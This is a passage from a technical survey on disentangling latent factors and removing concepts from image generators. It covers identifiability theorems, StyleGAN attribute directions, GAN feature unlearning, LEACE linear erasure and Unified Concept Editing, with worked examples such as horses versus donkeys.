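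Because k is usually unknown, the algorithm from Locatello and colleagues estimates it. The algorithm encodes both pictures and measures the difference between them in each latent. Where that difference is below the midpoint between the largest and smallest differences, it averages the latent's two values. Across five data sets, the researchers compared 6,000 models trained on pairs with 9,000 unsupervised ones. The pair-trained models did consistently better, and their reconstruction loss was good enough to choose among them without labels. The method worked best when few factors changed between the two pictures.

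But the researchers made these pairs themselves, by drawing new values for known factors. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, had already analysed pairs for which the data record what the pictures have in common. Older methods that relied on such records performed worse when several factors had changed but the record named only one. For removing "horse", the ideal pair would be two photographs of the same scene, with and without the horse, but ordinary web collections contain few such pairs.

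An auxiliary variable can also help identify the factors. This is an observed quantity u, such as a class label or a time, that affects how the factors are distributed. Identifiable variational autoencoders use such a variable and assume that the factors are independent given u. According to *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026), the main requirement is that the distributions p(z | u) are sufficiently diverse. Suppose h and d both have variance 1 in one class of pictures, while in another h has variance 4 and d still has variance 1. The rotated latents a and b are independent in the first class but have covariance (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 in the second, so they violate the independence assumption and can be ruled out.

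How much a class label reveals depends on which classes there are. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) uses sharks and turtles as an example. Both classes come with "ocean", but only sharks come with "predator" and "sleek body", and only turtles with "shell". Comparing the two classes separates what is peculiar to sharks from everything that turtles have, but separating "predator" from "sleek body" requires other classes. Identifying something like lighting, which doesn't depend on the class, requires further conditions. By the same reasoning, a label that groups horses and donkeys together as "farm animal" would do little to separate them.

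Interventions change the factors directly, as when an experimenter moves one joint of a robot arm. In *Beyond identifiability*, Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) show that the number of interventions need grow only logarithmically, even if each one affects several unknown factors. Their guarantees hold for finite amounts of data, which is rare in this literature, but require the factors to combine through a mixing matrix. Interventions also don't reveal the factors' names. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) proves that, for interventions on single factors, knowing which interventions share a target is equivalent to knowing the targets up to their order.

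*Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) brings identifiable autoencoders, interventions and several related approaches into one framework. All of these rely on structured variation across observed conditions, which data collected for other purposes may lack. *Synergy Between Sufficient Changes and Sparse Mixing Procedure for Disentangled Representation Learning* (2025) describes the usual assumptions as hard to meet in real settings.

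Results for diffusion models follow the same pattern. Wang, Mirza and colleagues (2025), in *Can Diffusion Models Disentangle?*, prove that a diffusion model can learn a representation of a sample's content that carries almost no information about its style, but the model has to observe the style during training. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) looks for factors in the representations of a pretrained diffusion model, which also requires temporal or auxiliary information.

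### Identifying factors without labels or pairs

Some recent theorems need no extra observations and restrict the generator instead. Manring and Huang (2026), in *Kinks vs. Smoothness*, assume that the factors are independent and follow a distribution with a kink, such as the Laplace distribution with its pointed peak. They also require the generator and its inverse to be real analytic, meaning that each function equals its Taylor series near every point. The construction of Locatello and colleagues then fails because converting a Laplace variable into a normal one and back is not analytic. The order, sign and position of the latents remain ambiguous.

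Manring and Huang trained such models on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and found several latents that each controlled a recognisable attribute. However, the theorem's guarantee may mean little in practice for factors with a limited range, because analytic functions on a bounded region can approximate the mixing it rules out arbitrarily closely.

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, drop independence altogether. Their main conditions are that different factors push the picture in perpendicular directions,

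(∂x/∂zᵢ) · (∂x/∂zⱼ) = 0 whenever i ≠ j,

and that every combination of factor values can occur, even if some are rare. Together with some technical conditions, these make the factors identifiable. It helps to picture two factors that fill a square. A plain rotation keeps the directions perpendicular but turns the square into a diamond, where an extreme value of one latent leaves no freedom for the other. The function f from the impossibility theorem keeps the square but stretches it unevenly, so the directions stop being perpendicular.

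In 720 training runs with three, six or nine synthetic factors, models trained to keep the directions perpendicular recovered the factors far better than unconstrained models, and did about as well when the factors were dependent as when they were independent. Enforcing perpendicularity efficiently on high-dimensional data is still an open problem. It also isn't obvious that the directions for horses and donkeys are perpendicular, because adding either animal at the same spot changes many of the same pixels in similar ways. The perpendicular directions might instead correspond to "some hoofed animal" and "longer ears".

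Other proposals constrain the generator's derivatives differently. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) uses the geometry of the factors' effects on the data, and *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) assumes that each observed quantity depends on few latents. None of these theorems contradicts the earlier one, because each excludes the generators that the earlier proof relies on. An engineer would still have to judge whether the images at hand meet the conditions, and may not be able to tell from the images alone.

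### Factors that occur together

The standard data sets contain every combination of factors equally often, but real collections contain far more saddled horses than saddled donkeys. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) studied the effect of such correlations with 4,260 models. Their opening example is foot length and body height, which are correlated in any real population, although we can imagine either one changing without the other.

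Correlation between the factors makes the problem worse. In the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, a disentangled model fits the data exactly as well as countless entangled ones. Träuble and colleagues prove that when the factors are dependent and the model's latents have a fixed, independent distribution, a disentangled model can't reach the best fit. Such a model draws foot length and height separately, so it produces too many tall people with tiny feet. Training that rewards a good fit may therefore favour entangled models.

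For the experiments, Träuble and colleagues took existing data sets and sampled them so that two factors, c₁ and c₂, went together:

p(c₁, c₂) ∝ exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ²).

Here α matches the ranges of the two factors, and a small σ means a strong correlation. In one set of images of simple 3D shapes, the object's size rose with the viewing angle. The experiments used the same six kinds of autoencoder as Locatello and colleagues. When the correlation was strong, two latents typically each combined both factors. One followed the main trend, with size and angle increasing together, and the other followed deviations from it, much like a and b in the rotated example.

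They measured how hard it was to separate each pair of factors, with higher values for more entanglement:

| Correlation in training | Size and angle | Median of the other pairs | Size and angle after 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (σ = 0.2) | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Medium (σ = 0.4) | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Weak (σ = 0.7) | 0.13 | 0.09 | – |
| None | 0.08 | 0.08 | – |

The effect was smaller on the other datasets. At the strongest correlation, the correlated pair scored 0.17 on dSprites, against 0.13 for other pairs, and 0.20 against 0.16 on images of a robot arm. The damage was local in every case, and the usual scores, computed over all factors, were not enough to reveal it.

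The last column of the table shows the results of a simple repair. Träuble and colleagues used 100 labelled images to find the two entangled latents, fitted a linear regression to predict the true size and angle from them, and replaced the latents with the predictions. Using 10,000 labelled images instead of 100 lowered the strong-correlation score only from 0.17 to 0.15. The repair failed in some settings because the correlation had spread beyond two latents or because a factor, such as colour, had no natural order. A nonlinear regression helped in those cases.

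Training on pairs of images that differed in one factor worked better still. It often gave perfect DCI disentanglement, even though the pairs followed the correlation and never showed, for example, a large object from an angle that went with small ones. So the latents don't have to reproduce a correlation in the training data, as long as other information shows which changes come from the same factor.

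### Labels for the target

These results make labels for the target nearly unavoidable in concept removal. Even the strongest of these theorems do not determine the order of the latents, so someone must compare pictures with and without horses to find the latent that represents them. Labels for "horse" alone may also be too few. The repair by Träuble and colleagues used labels for both of the correlated factors, and an engineer who wants to remove horses but keep donkeys would probably need labels for donkeys too.

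Text-to-image models have some of this information because their training images come with captions. A caption is an auxiliary variable, so the impossibility theorem doesn't apply directly to these models. But caption writers choose what to mention. They may name the horse and leave out the saddle, or use one word for several things that an engineer would like to treat separately. A concept that nobody labelled, in a caption or anywhere else, may have its own latent by luck, but a good fit to the training images is no evidence that it does.

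A reasonable reply is that practical models have useful inductive biases and often do better than the theorem might suggest. For example, some face generators have usable directions for age and eyeglasses. Wang, Mirza and colleagues suspect that common image and speech datasets themselves favour disentanglement, because some methods work well without a theoretical reason to.

Simon and colleagues traced one such bias to a detail of the variational autoencoder. Its encoder gives each latent an independent spread, which indirectly encourages latents to affect the picture in perpendicular directions. When they replaced this distribution in a β-VAE with a more flexible one and changed nothing else, average DCI disentanglement fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on images of 3D shapes.

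The reply is right that disentangled latents can arise without labels, but it is a much weaker basis for removing a chosen concept. The autoencoders in the 12,000-model experiment had this same bias, and their scores still depended heavily on the random seed. A bias also favours the factors that suit it, which may not include the one somebody wants to remove. This is a good reason to use labels from the start when searching for a concept's latents, as supervised sparse autoencoders do with the activations of a trained model.

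## Attributes in the latent spaces of real generators

Developers train most image generators only to produce convincing pictures, so any separation between factors is a by-product. Researchers have studied this separation most closely in GANs that generate portraits, where the factors are attributes such as age, smile and eyeglasses. Most of this work dates from 2019 to 2023. Diffusion models have since replaced GANs for most purposes, but they share many of the same difficulties.

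### Three latent spaces in one generator

StyleGAN, a family of GANs known for realistic portraits, turns random numbers into a picture in stages, with three main latent spaces:

1. Z is the starting point. The program draws 512 independent numbers from a standard normal distribution.
2. W comes next. A small network maps z to another 512 numbers, w. Nothing prescribes their distribution, so W can adapt to the way attributes are distributed in real faces.
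3. S, or StyleSpace, lies inside the generator. Each layer uses its own learned linear map (plus a constant) to turn w into style parameters, and each parameter adjusts one channel of that layer. A full-size StyleGAN2 has 9,088 of them.

Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, used DCI to compare the three spaces. They generated 500,000 portraits and labelled them with 40 attribute classifiers. They kept the 31 attributes that were present in more than 5% of portraits and absent from more than 5%, and scored each space on the clearest examples. Alaluf, Patashnik and colleagues (2022), in *Third Time's the Charm?*, repeated the measurement on StyleGAN3. Informativeness here is the predictor's accuracy, so higher is better in every column.

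| Generator and space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| StyleGAN2, W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| StyleGAN2, S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| StyleGAN3, Z | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| StyleGAN3, W | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| StyleGAN3, S | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.99 |

Disentanglement rises at each stage in both generators. The newer generator isn't better throughout, since its W is more entangled than its predecessor's.

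Some of the advantage of S may come from its size, because extra latents can inflate the DCI score and S has almost 18 times as many as W. But size is unlikely to explain all of it. Wu and colleagues also tested W+, an extended version of W that gives each layer its own w and has 9,216 numbers, slightly more than S. On a separate set of images, W+ scored 0.54 for disentanglement and S scored 0.63.

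The high scores for S suggest that single channels might control single attributes. Wu and colleagues looked for such channels by comparing pictures that showed an attribute to the average over all pictures and finding the channels that differed most consistently. They checked the top 30 channels by hand for each of 26 attributes. Sixteen attributes, including smiling, lipstick and grey hair, had at least one channel of their own. The other ten, such as "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones", had none.

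Eyeglasses had four such channels, and a check of only 30 may have missed others. Age is harder still because it is a combination of factors in this space, some of which an engineer would want to keep. Wrinkles, grey hair and glasses each had their own channels, but changing "young" required changing several at once.

### A direction for each attribute

Many editing methods look for a direction in latent space instead of a single latent. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, introduced a simple way to find one, called InterFaceGAN:

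1. Generate 500,000 portraits and use a classifier to score each one for an attribute, such as eyeglasses.
2. Keep the 10,000 portraits with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest.
3. Train a linear classifier on 70% of their latent vectors, to find a flat boundary between the two groups.
4. Take the vector n of length 1 that is perpendicular to the boundary. This is the eyeglasses direction.

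Replacing z with z + αn adds glasses if α is positive and removes them if α is negative. The method assumes that the eyeglasses score is proportional to nᵀz, the signed distance from the boundary.

Shen and colleagues first tested this on PGGAN, an older generator without W or S. The eyeglasses boundary correctly classified 95.6% of clear-cut portraits held out from training, but only 80.1% of the remaining random portraits. The attribute classifier is less reliable on ambiguous faces, which may explain part of the difference.

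The angle between two attribute directions also measures how entangled the attributes are. The coordinates of z are independent standard normal variables, so under the linear assumption two attribute scores have correlation n₁ᵀn₂, the cosine of that angle, and are uncorrelated when the directions are perpendicular. In PGGAN the cosine was 0.38 for age and eyeglasses and 0.52 for gender and eyeglasses, close to the correlations in the generated portraits (0.35 and 0.47). The pose direction was nearly perpendicular to the other attribute directions.

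If two directions are not perpendicular, one can subtract the overlap. To change attribute 1 without attribute 2, Shen and colleagues replaced n₁ with

n₁ − (n₁ᵀn₂) n₂.

With a cosine of 0.38, one step along the original age direction also moves the face 0.38 steps towards glasses. The corrected direction doesn't move it towards glasses, and still moves it 1 − 0.38² ≈ 0.86 steps towards old age. In the paper's examples, the same kind of projection aged a face without making it more masculine.

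Wu and colleagues later compared InterFaceGAN directions in W with single channels in S. They changed gender, grey hair or lipstick by a fixed amount and measured how far the classifier outputs for other attributes moved. The single channels affected the other attributes less in all three cases. But the classifiers had learned correlations between attributes. The lipstick classifier could miss lipstick on a man, for example, so Wu and colleagues used the change in its output instead of its yes-or-no classification.

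### Age and eyeglasses

Older people wear glasses more often than younger people, and face generators reproduce this pattern. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, found that adding glasses to PGGAN's faces made them look much older, while ageing the faces hardly affected the glasses. This asymmetry is a problem for someone who wants to remove glasses, because reversing the direction that adds them would probably also make people look younger.

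In StyleGAN, editing a face to look older could also add glasses. Projection solved this in Z but not in W, even though W is the better space by most measures. Almost all the attribute directions in W, including those for age and eyeglasses, were already perpendicular to each other, so projection had almost nothing to subtract.

Perpendicular directions are a guarantee only if the attributes depend on the latents in a linear way. Suppose that one latent, w₁, makes a face older, and that the generator draws glasses according to

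w₂ + max(0, w₁ − 1).

If w₁ is below 1 in most faces, usually only w₂ affects the eyeglasses, and a linear classifier will find an eyeglasses direction close to w₂, which is perpendicular to the age direction. Raising w₁ from 0 to 1 adds no glasses, but raising it from 0 to 3 has the same effect as raising w₂ by 2. This example is much simpler than StyleGAN, but Shen and colleagues also suspected that linear boundaries were inaccurate in W and that non-linear ones might do better.

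In *SC²GAN*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) traced the problem to an imbalance in FFHQ, the photographs used to train StyleGAN. Age and eyeglasses were correlated both in those photographs and in 500,000 portraits generated by StyleGAN2. Old faces in W mostly wear glasses, so a boundary between old and young faces also partly separates faces with glasses from faces without them.

To fix this, they gave the classifier more examples of the rare combinations. They first applied the age edit to only some of the generator's layers, which can produce an old face without glasses. They then searched W for a vector that would reproduce this face, added many such vectors to the training set and retrained the direction. The new age direction no longer added glasses, and edits to the other attributes they tested also had fewer side effects.

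This suggests that much of the entanglement was in the direction rather than the generator. W contained old people without glasses, but too few to influence the classifier. Selecting the rare cases from the existing portraits worked less well and made edited faces unnaturally dark, probably because the generator had little training in those regions. The remedy also has to start from an edit that at least roughly separates the two attributes, and somebody has to know which attributes to separate.

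### Editing a picture and changing the generator

All these methods edit attributes in individual pictures. Using the same direction to stop the generator from ever producing glasses would require much more. A user editing one portrait needs only one latent vector that gives nearly the same face without glasses, and can adjust the step by eye and discard bad results. An engineer would have to make sure that no usable latent vector gives a face with glasses, and that everything else stays intact in pictures that nobody checks. Anyone can also put the glasses back by following the direction the other way, unless the generator itself is changed.

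Moon, Cho and Kim (2024), in *Feature Unlearning for Pre-trained GANs and VAEs*, attempted this harder task. Their method needs no access to the original training data:

1. A user or a classifier sorts generated pictures into those with the target attribute and those without it.
2. Subtracting the mean latent vector of the second group from that of the first gives a target vector, zₑ.
3. For each new random vector z, the program calculates its projection p = zₑᵀz / ‖zₑ‖. If p reaches a threshold t, halfway between the typical values for the two groups, the program treats the picture as containing the attribute.
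4. Training adjusts a copy g of the original generator f. Below the threshold, g should give the same picture as f. Above it, with zₑ scaled to length 1, g(z) should match f(z − (p − t)zₑ).

For example, if t is 1 and a vector has p = 2.5, the copy learns to produce the picture that the original would give if the vector were moved 1.5 steps away from the attribute.

Moon and colleagues tested the method on the thickness and slant of handwritten digits, on bangs and beards in the celebrity faces of CelebA, and on bangs, beards, hats and glasses in FFHQ. Where they could, they compared the result with a model trained only on pictures without the attribute. These are some of the percentages of generated pictures that showed the target:

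| Generator and attribute | Before | After unlearning | Trained without the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, slanted digits | 10.92 | 1.25 | 1.31 |
| VDVAE, beard | 7.22 | 2.41 | 1.09 |
| ProgGAN (PGGAN), bangs | 6.74 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| StyleGAN, beard | 21.96 | 1.37 | – |
| StyleGAN, glasses | 6.16 | 0.19 | – |

Removal worked nearly as well as retraining in most cases and was much faster, taking about ten minutes on four graphics processors for the face data sets. Image quality fell slightly in StyleGAN. Its Fréchet inception distance, which measures the difference between generated and real pictures, rose from about 21 to between 24 and 26.

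Moon and colleagues tested whether unlearning glasses changed other attributes, which the percentages and quality scores don't show. They asked 13 people to compare pairs of pictures that StyleGAN generated from the same latent vector before and after unlearning. On average, participants judged that only the glasses had changed in 45% of cases, that one or two other features had changed in 43%, and that more than two had changed in 12%. The study is small, but it tests for unintended changes more directly than the automatic scores do.

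Moon and colleagues attribute this damage to the entanglement of glasses with youth. The training procedure makes the damage hard to avoid. If moving a face along zₑ removes the glasses and also makes the person younger, the copy learns to produce the younger face, and fine-tuning makes the direction's error a permanent property of the generator. Moon and colleagues write that the method can succeed if the projection detects the target "while disentangling the other features", and they suggest better disentanglement methods as future work.

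Another experiment tested whether an attacker could bring the attribute back. An automatic search, guided by a classifier for bangs, made small changes to the latent vectors of a ProgGAN model that had unlearned bangs. The share of pictures with bangs rose from 0.96% to 5.54%. The same search on the original model raised it from 3.54% to 14.28%. Unlearning therefore gave some protection, but the unlearned model under attack still produced bangs more often than the original did without an attack.

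Later work on unlearning in GANs has narrower targets. *LEGATO* (2026) fine-tunes EG3D, a face generator built on StyleGAN2, so that it stops reconstructing one person from the latent code of a single photograph. The paper then tests the model on other photographs of the same person, since success with one latent code would not show that the model had lost the identity.

### The bottleneck of a diffusion model

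Diffusion models have no clear counterpart to W. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) points out that "latent space" can refer to several parts of such a model, including the text encoder's output and the compressed image. The closest match for editing is the h-space, which Kwon, Jeong and Uh proposed in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space* (2022). It consists of the activations of the U-Net's deepest layer, the bottleneck, at every step of generation.

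Edits in h-space work much as they do in a GAN. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) took the difference between the activations for a smiling and a non-smiling person and added part of it to another person's activations, which produced a smile. They found other directions without labels by looking for those along which the activations varied most. Several corresponded to pose, gender, age or smile, though someone had to look at the images to identify them. When a direction changed more than one attribute, they used projection to separate the attributes, as in InterFaceGAN.

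The U-Net's bottleneck activations, known as h-space, do not determine the whole image. When Haas and colleagues swapped these activations between two portraits, high-level attributes such as gender switched, but the backgrounds stayed in place. The U-Net also has skip connections that carry information around the bottleneck. This hardly matters for adding a smile, but a concept blocked at the bottleneck might still reach the image by another route.

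Many newer diffusion models are transformers, which have no U-Net bottleneck. *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis* (2026) proposes self-attention activations in the middle and deeper layers as the counterpart of h-space and uses them to detect and suppress content.

Correlated attributes remain a problem in recent face editors. *CompSlider* (2025) gives users a slider for each attribute, but without an extra training term to prevent it, changing a person's age could also change their smile. Like *SC²GAN*, it attributes the problem to unbalanced combinations of attributes in the training data. *Training-Free Disentangled Text-Guided Image Editing via Sparse Latent Constraints* (2025) shows an older editor adding make-up to men when asked only for bangs, and reduces the effect by changing fewer latents. *AttDiff-GAN* (2026) trains a separate network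 to make the edits instead of using latent directions, because the directions for different attributes are often not perpendicular.

Projection is still useful when the unwanted attribute is known. In *Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation* (2026), some edits of facial expression also made glasses appear. Subtracting an eyeglasses direction, learned from labelled faces, suppressed the glasses.

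### Directions in text

Directions can also be found in text-to-image models. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) encodes many prompts with and without an attribute and averages the differences between their text vectors. Adding a multiple of this average to another prompt's vectors should add the attribute to the picture. Similar arithmetic works for objects. In *DOS* (2025), adding the difference between "chocolate" and "bread" to the vector for "pretzel" turned a bread-like pretzel into a chocolate-coated one. *Attribute Token Arithmetic* (2026) works with generators that build pictures token by token instead of removing noise. It learns directions from a reference image and a pair of prompts, such as "a cat" and "a fat cat".

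These directions are convenient because the attribute's name serves as the label. But *SCALEX* (2025) cautions that they mainly reflect patterns in language and reveal little about the generator's own latents. They also affect only the prompts they are applied to, so the attribute could still leak through other prompts.

Attributes that are separate in the text vectors may not stay separate as the image is generated. Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg (2025) tested this in *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion*, using 1,000 nouns that people had rated for 229 attributes, such as whether the object is dangerous or has a tail. At several points in Stable Diffusion, they trained one linear model per attribute to predict its ratings from the activations. They counted two attributes as entangled if the weights of their models were significantly similar or opposite,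 and they compared the human ratings for each pair of attributes in the same way.

| Where in Stable Diffusion | Pairs entangled only in the model | Pairs entangled only in human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP text encoder | 3.7% | 31.5% |
| U-Net bottleneck | 10.1% | 19.0% |
| U-Net output | 20.2% | 4.0% |

The text encoder separated many attributes that go together in people's ratings, while the U-Net's output mixed many attributes that do not go together in those ratings. The bottleneck fell between the two, which fits its reputation as a good place for editing. Braunstein and colleagues measured which attributes a linear model could predict, but did not change any activations to see how the image changed. Still, their results are a reason not to judge a removal method only by how cleanly it separates concepts in the text vectors.

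## Removing a direction and the cost of correlation

Engineers mostly use the attribute directions of face generators to edit one picture at a time. They can also subtract a direction from all the activations that pass through a layer, so that later layers no longer receive it. This operation is called linear concept erasure, and exact results describe the smallest change that removes a concept and what else is lost with it.

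### Hiding a concept from linear classifiers

Let x be the activations at one layer, and let z be 1 if the picture contains a horse and 0 otherwise. A linear classifier predicts z from a weighted sum of the activations. The activations are linearly guarded if no such classifier has a lower average loss than the best constant prediction.

*LEACE* (2023) proves that this holds exactly when pictures with and without horses have the same average activations or, equivalently, when every coordinate of x has zero covariance with z. The result covers all convex loss functions. With any such function, a linear classifier's average loss on a group is at least what it would be if every picture in the group had the group's average activations. If the two groups have the same average, the classifier therefore can't do better than making the same prediction for every picture. However, *Erasing the Wrong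 Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score may still rank pictures with the concept above the others more often than chance.

Many edits make the averages equal, and the crudest of them replaces all activations with a constant. LEACE, which stands for least-squares concept erasure, makes the smallest such edit. For a yes-or-no concept it is

r(x) = x − σ · [σᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [σᵀΣ⁻¹σ],

where μ is the mean of the activations, Σ is their covariance matrix and σ lists the covariance of each coordinate with z. The first bracket is the best linear prediction of z from x, relative to its average. The edit subtracts a multiple of σ in proportion to this prediction.

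LEACE first rescales the activations so that all directions are uncorrelated and have the same variance. Only one direction is then correlated with z. LEACE deletes that direction and undoes the rescaling. No smaller edit works, because every valid linear edit has to delete that direction, and changing anything else would only add to the average squared change.

The smallest edit that removes a concept is usually not the perpendicular projection that face editors use. In an example from *LEACE*, x₁ and z are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, while x₂ = x₁ + z. Only x₂ is correlated with z. A perpendicular projection sets x₂ to 0, for an average squared change of 2. LEACE replaces x₂ with x₁, which removes z but keeps everything else, for an average squared change of 1.

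The difference also appears in real networks. The researchers removed information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B. Its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an earlier method based on perpendicular projection. Removing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69.

### What disappears with the target

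Even the smallest edit affects attributes that are correlated with the target. Let k be an attribute to keep, such as how much of a saddle is visible, and let r be its correlation with z. Scale both to mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that a linear classifier could read z perfectly from the activations before the edit. LEACE then replaces k with

k − r·z,

which has variance 1 − r². At r = 0.5, the edit leaves 75% of the kept attribute's variance. At r = 0.8 it leaves 36%, and at r = 0.95 only about 10%.

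The loss is larger if the activations predict z imperfectly. If the best linear prediction explains a share R² of the variance of z, the edit leaves 1 − r²/R² of the kept attribute, or 20% when r = 0.8 and R² = 0.8. The Oracle LEACE variant always leaves 1 − r², but it requires the true label of every example it edits, which a partly generated image may not have yet.

The edit depends on the correlation r in the pictures used to compute it. An engineer could bring r close to 0 by collecting enough pictures of saddles without horses and horses without saddles. The edit would then leave saddles unchanged, but on ordinary pictures a classifier could still use a saddle to predict a horse. That would be unacceptable for hiding a person's gender from a hiring system, but it is probably fine if the goal is only to stop the generator from drawing horses.

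Another option is to require the edit to preserve the kept attribute. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes SPLINCE, a method that guards the target while preserving the covariance between the activations and a chosen label. With k as that label and r = 0.8, meeting both conditions requires multiplying the surviving part of k by 1/0.36 ≈ 2.8. This restores the covariance but not the lost information, so the edited attribute still has a correlation of only 0.6 with the original.

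Removing a concept can do little damage to a correlated property when the activations also encode that property in many other ways. *LEACE* reports a test on short biographies in which gender and profession were correlated. After the edit, linear classifiers could no longer predict gender better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

### A limit for every kind of edit

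A non-linear edit might keep more than LEACE does. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) studies how much more, using mutual information I and entropy H. Let A be the concept, X the original activations and Y the edited ones. Erasure is perfect if I(Y; A) = 0, so that no classifier of any kind can recover the concept. Since Y depends on A only through X,

I(Y; X) = I(Y; A) + I(Y; X | A).

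The first term on the right is 0 and the second is at most H(X | A). A perfect edit can therefore keep no more than the information X carries beyond the concept. The proof assumes that X takes finitely many values and that pictures with and without the concept never have the same activations.

In a toy case, X records only whether a picture has a horse and whether it has a saddle. Half the pictures have a horse, and saddles appear in 90% of these and in 10% of the rest, so the correlation is 0.8. X then carries 1.47 bits, and perfect erasure can keep at most 0.47 of them.

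An edit can reach this limit by recording only whether the picture is typical, meaning that it has both a horse and a saddle or neither. Pictures are typical equally often with or without a horse, and with or without a saddle, so the record contains no information about either attribute on its own. The edit keeps as much information as possible but loses everything about saddles, the attribute somebody wanted to keep.

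Partial erasure has a similar limit. To keep u bits, an edit must leave at least u − H(X | A) bits of information about the target. In the toy case, keeping 1 bit means leaving at least 0.53 bits about the horse.

### Unified Concept Editing

The best-known edit of this linear kind in image generators is Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues applied to Stable Diffusion in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023). In each cross-attention layer, UCE changes the two matrices that turn text vectors into keys and values. Let W₀ be one of these matrices, and let c be the text vector of a concept to erase. The new matrix W should give the same output for c as W₀ gives for a harmless replacement c*, such as "art" for a painter's style or an empty prompt for nudity. For concepts on a list to preserve, W should give the same output as W₀.

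Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write the objective with explicit weights:

Σᵢ ‖Wcᵢ − W₀cᵢ*‖² + λ₁ Σⱼ ‖Wcⱼ − W₀cⱼ‖² + λ₂ ‖W − W₀‖².

The first sum runs over the concepts to erase and the second over those to preserve. The last term penalises any change to the matrix. Since everything is quadratic, one formula gives the best W, with no training:

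W = W₀ (Σᵢ cᵢ*cᵢᵀ + λ₁ Σⱼ cⱼcⱼᵀ + λ₂I) (Σᵢ cᵢcᵢᵀ + λ₁ Σⱼ cⱼcⱼᵀ + λ₂I)⁻¹.

If every replacement equals its target, the two large brackets cancel and W stays at W₀. *Empty SPACE* (2026) builds a sparser edit on the same formula and notes that the λ₂ term guarantees the inverse exists.

### A neighbour at cosine 0.8

A small example shows what this formula can and cannot do for a neighbour. Suppose the text vectors of "horse" and "donkey" have length 1 and cosine 0.8, so that in suitable coordinates

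horse = (1, 0) and donkey = (0.8, 0.6).

Erasing "horse" means changing the matrix so that its output for "horse" moves by a vector d. The smallest such change adds d·(1, 0) to the matrix. Multiplying the row (1, 0) by the text vector for "donkey" gives 0.8, so the matrix's output for "donkey" also moves, by 0.8d.

An edit can also leave "donkey" unchanged. The row must then give 1 for "horse" and 0 for "donkey", and the smallest such row is (1, −4/3). Its length is 5/3, so the edit is 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 times as large as before. In general, keeping a neighbour at cosine ρ unchanged enlarges the edit by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is about 3.2 at ρ = 0.95 and 7.1 at ρ = 0.99.

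The extra size can disturb unlisted concepts. Suppose "jockey" has cosine 0.6 with "horse" and 0 with "donkey", so its vector is (0.6, −0.8). The table shows how far each output moves, in multiples of d. The last row uses UCE's formula with both weights set to 0.1, as Gong and colleagues did.

| Edit | Horse | Donkey | Jockey | Size of edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest edit | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1 |
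| Donkey held fixed | 1 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| UCE, both weights 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.92 |

Holding the donkey fixed makes the jockey move further than the horse does. The jockey is the worst case because its vector points exactly along the enlarged edit. A concept perpendicular to both horse and donkey would not move at all. UCE's weights give a compromise in which the horse moves less than intended and the donkey still moves by about half of d.

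UCE's results are encouraging when the targets are few and dissimilar. Gandikota and colleagues removed the ten object classes they had used to test ESD, one at a time and without specifying any concepts to preserve. Recognition of the target fell from 78.2% to 2.6%, while recognition of the other classes stayed about the same, at 78.2% before and 79.8% after. But the classes include a church, a fish and a golf ball, which are much less alike than a horse and a donkey.

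Larger edits did more harm. In another test with 1,000 artists, Gandikota and colleagues erased some and preserved the rest. They measured general damage with the CLIP score, which rates how well pictures match their captions. The score fell from 31.3 for the original model to 30.1 after 100 erasures and 21.1 after 500. The researchers suggest that the model needs a critical mass of artists to keep its general abilities. Conflicting constraints may also contribute to the damage, since Stable Diffusion's text vectors have 768 coordinates and no matrix can satisfy 1,000 independent constraints exactly.

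The side effects are clearer in newer generators. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) used UCE to remove objects from the diffusion model Flux. It removed the target from 87% of pictures, but other objects were recognisable in only 82%, compared with 95% in the unedited model. On Infinity-2B, which builds pictures from tokens, UCE removed the target from 72% of pictures, and other objects were recognisable in 69%, compared with 96% before editing. Performance also fell sharply when they removed up to ten concepts one after another, because the errors of successive edits add up.

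### Choosing a direction against kept concepts

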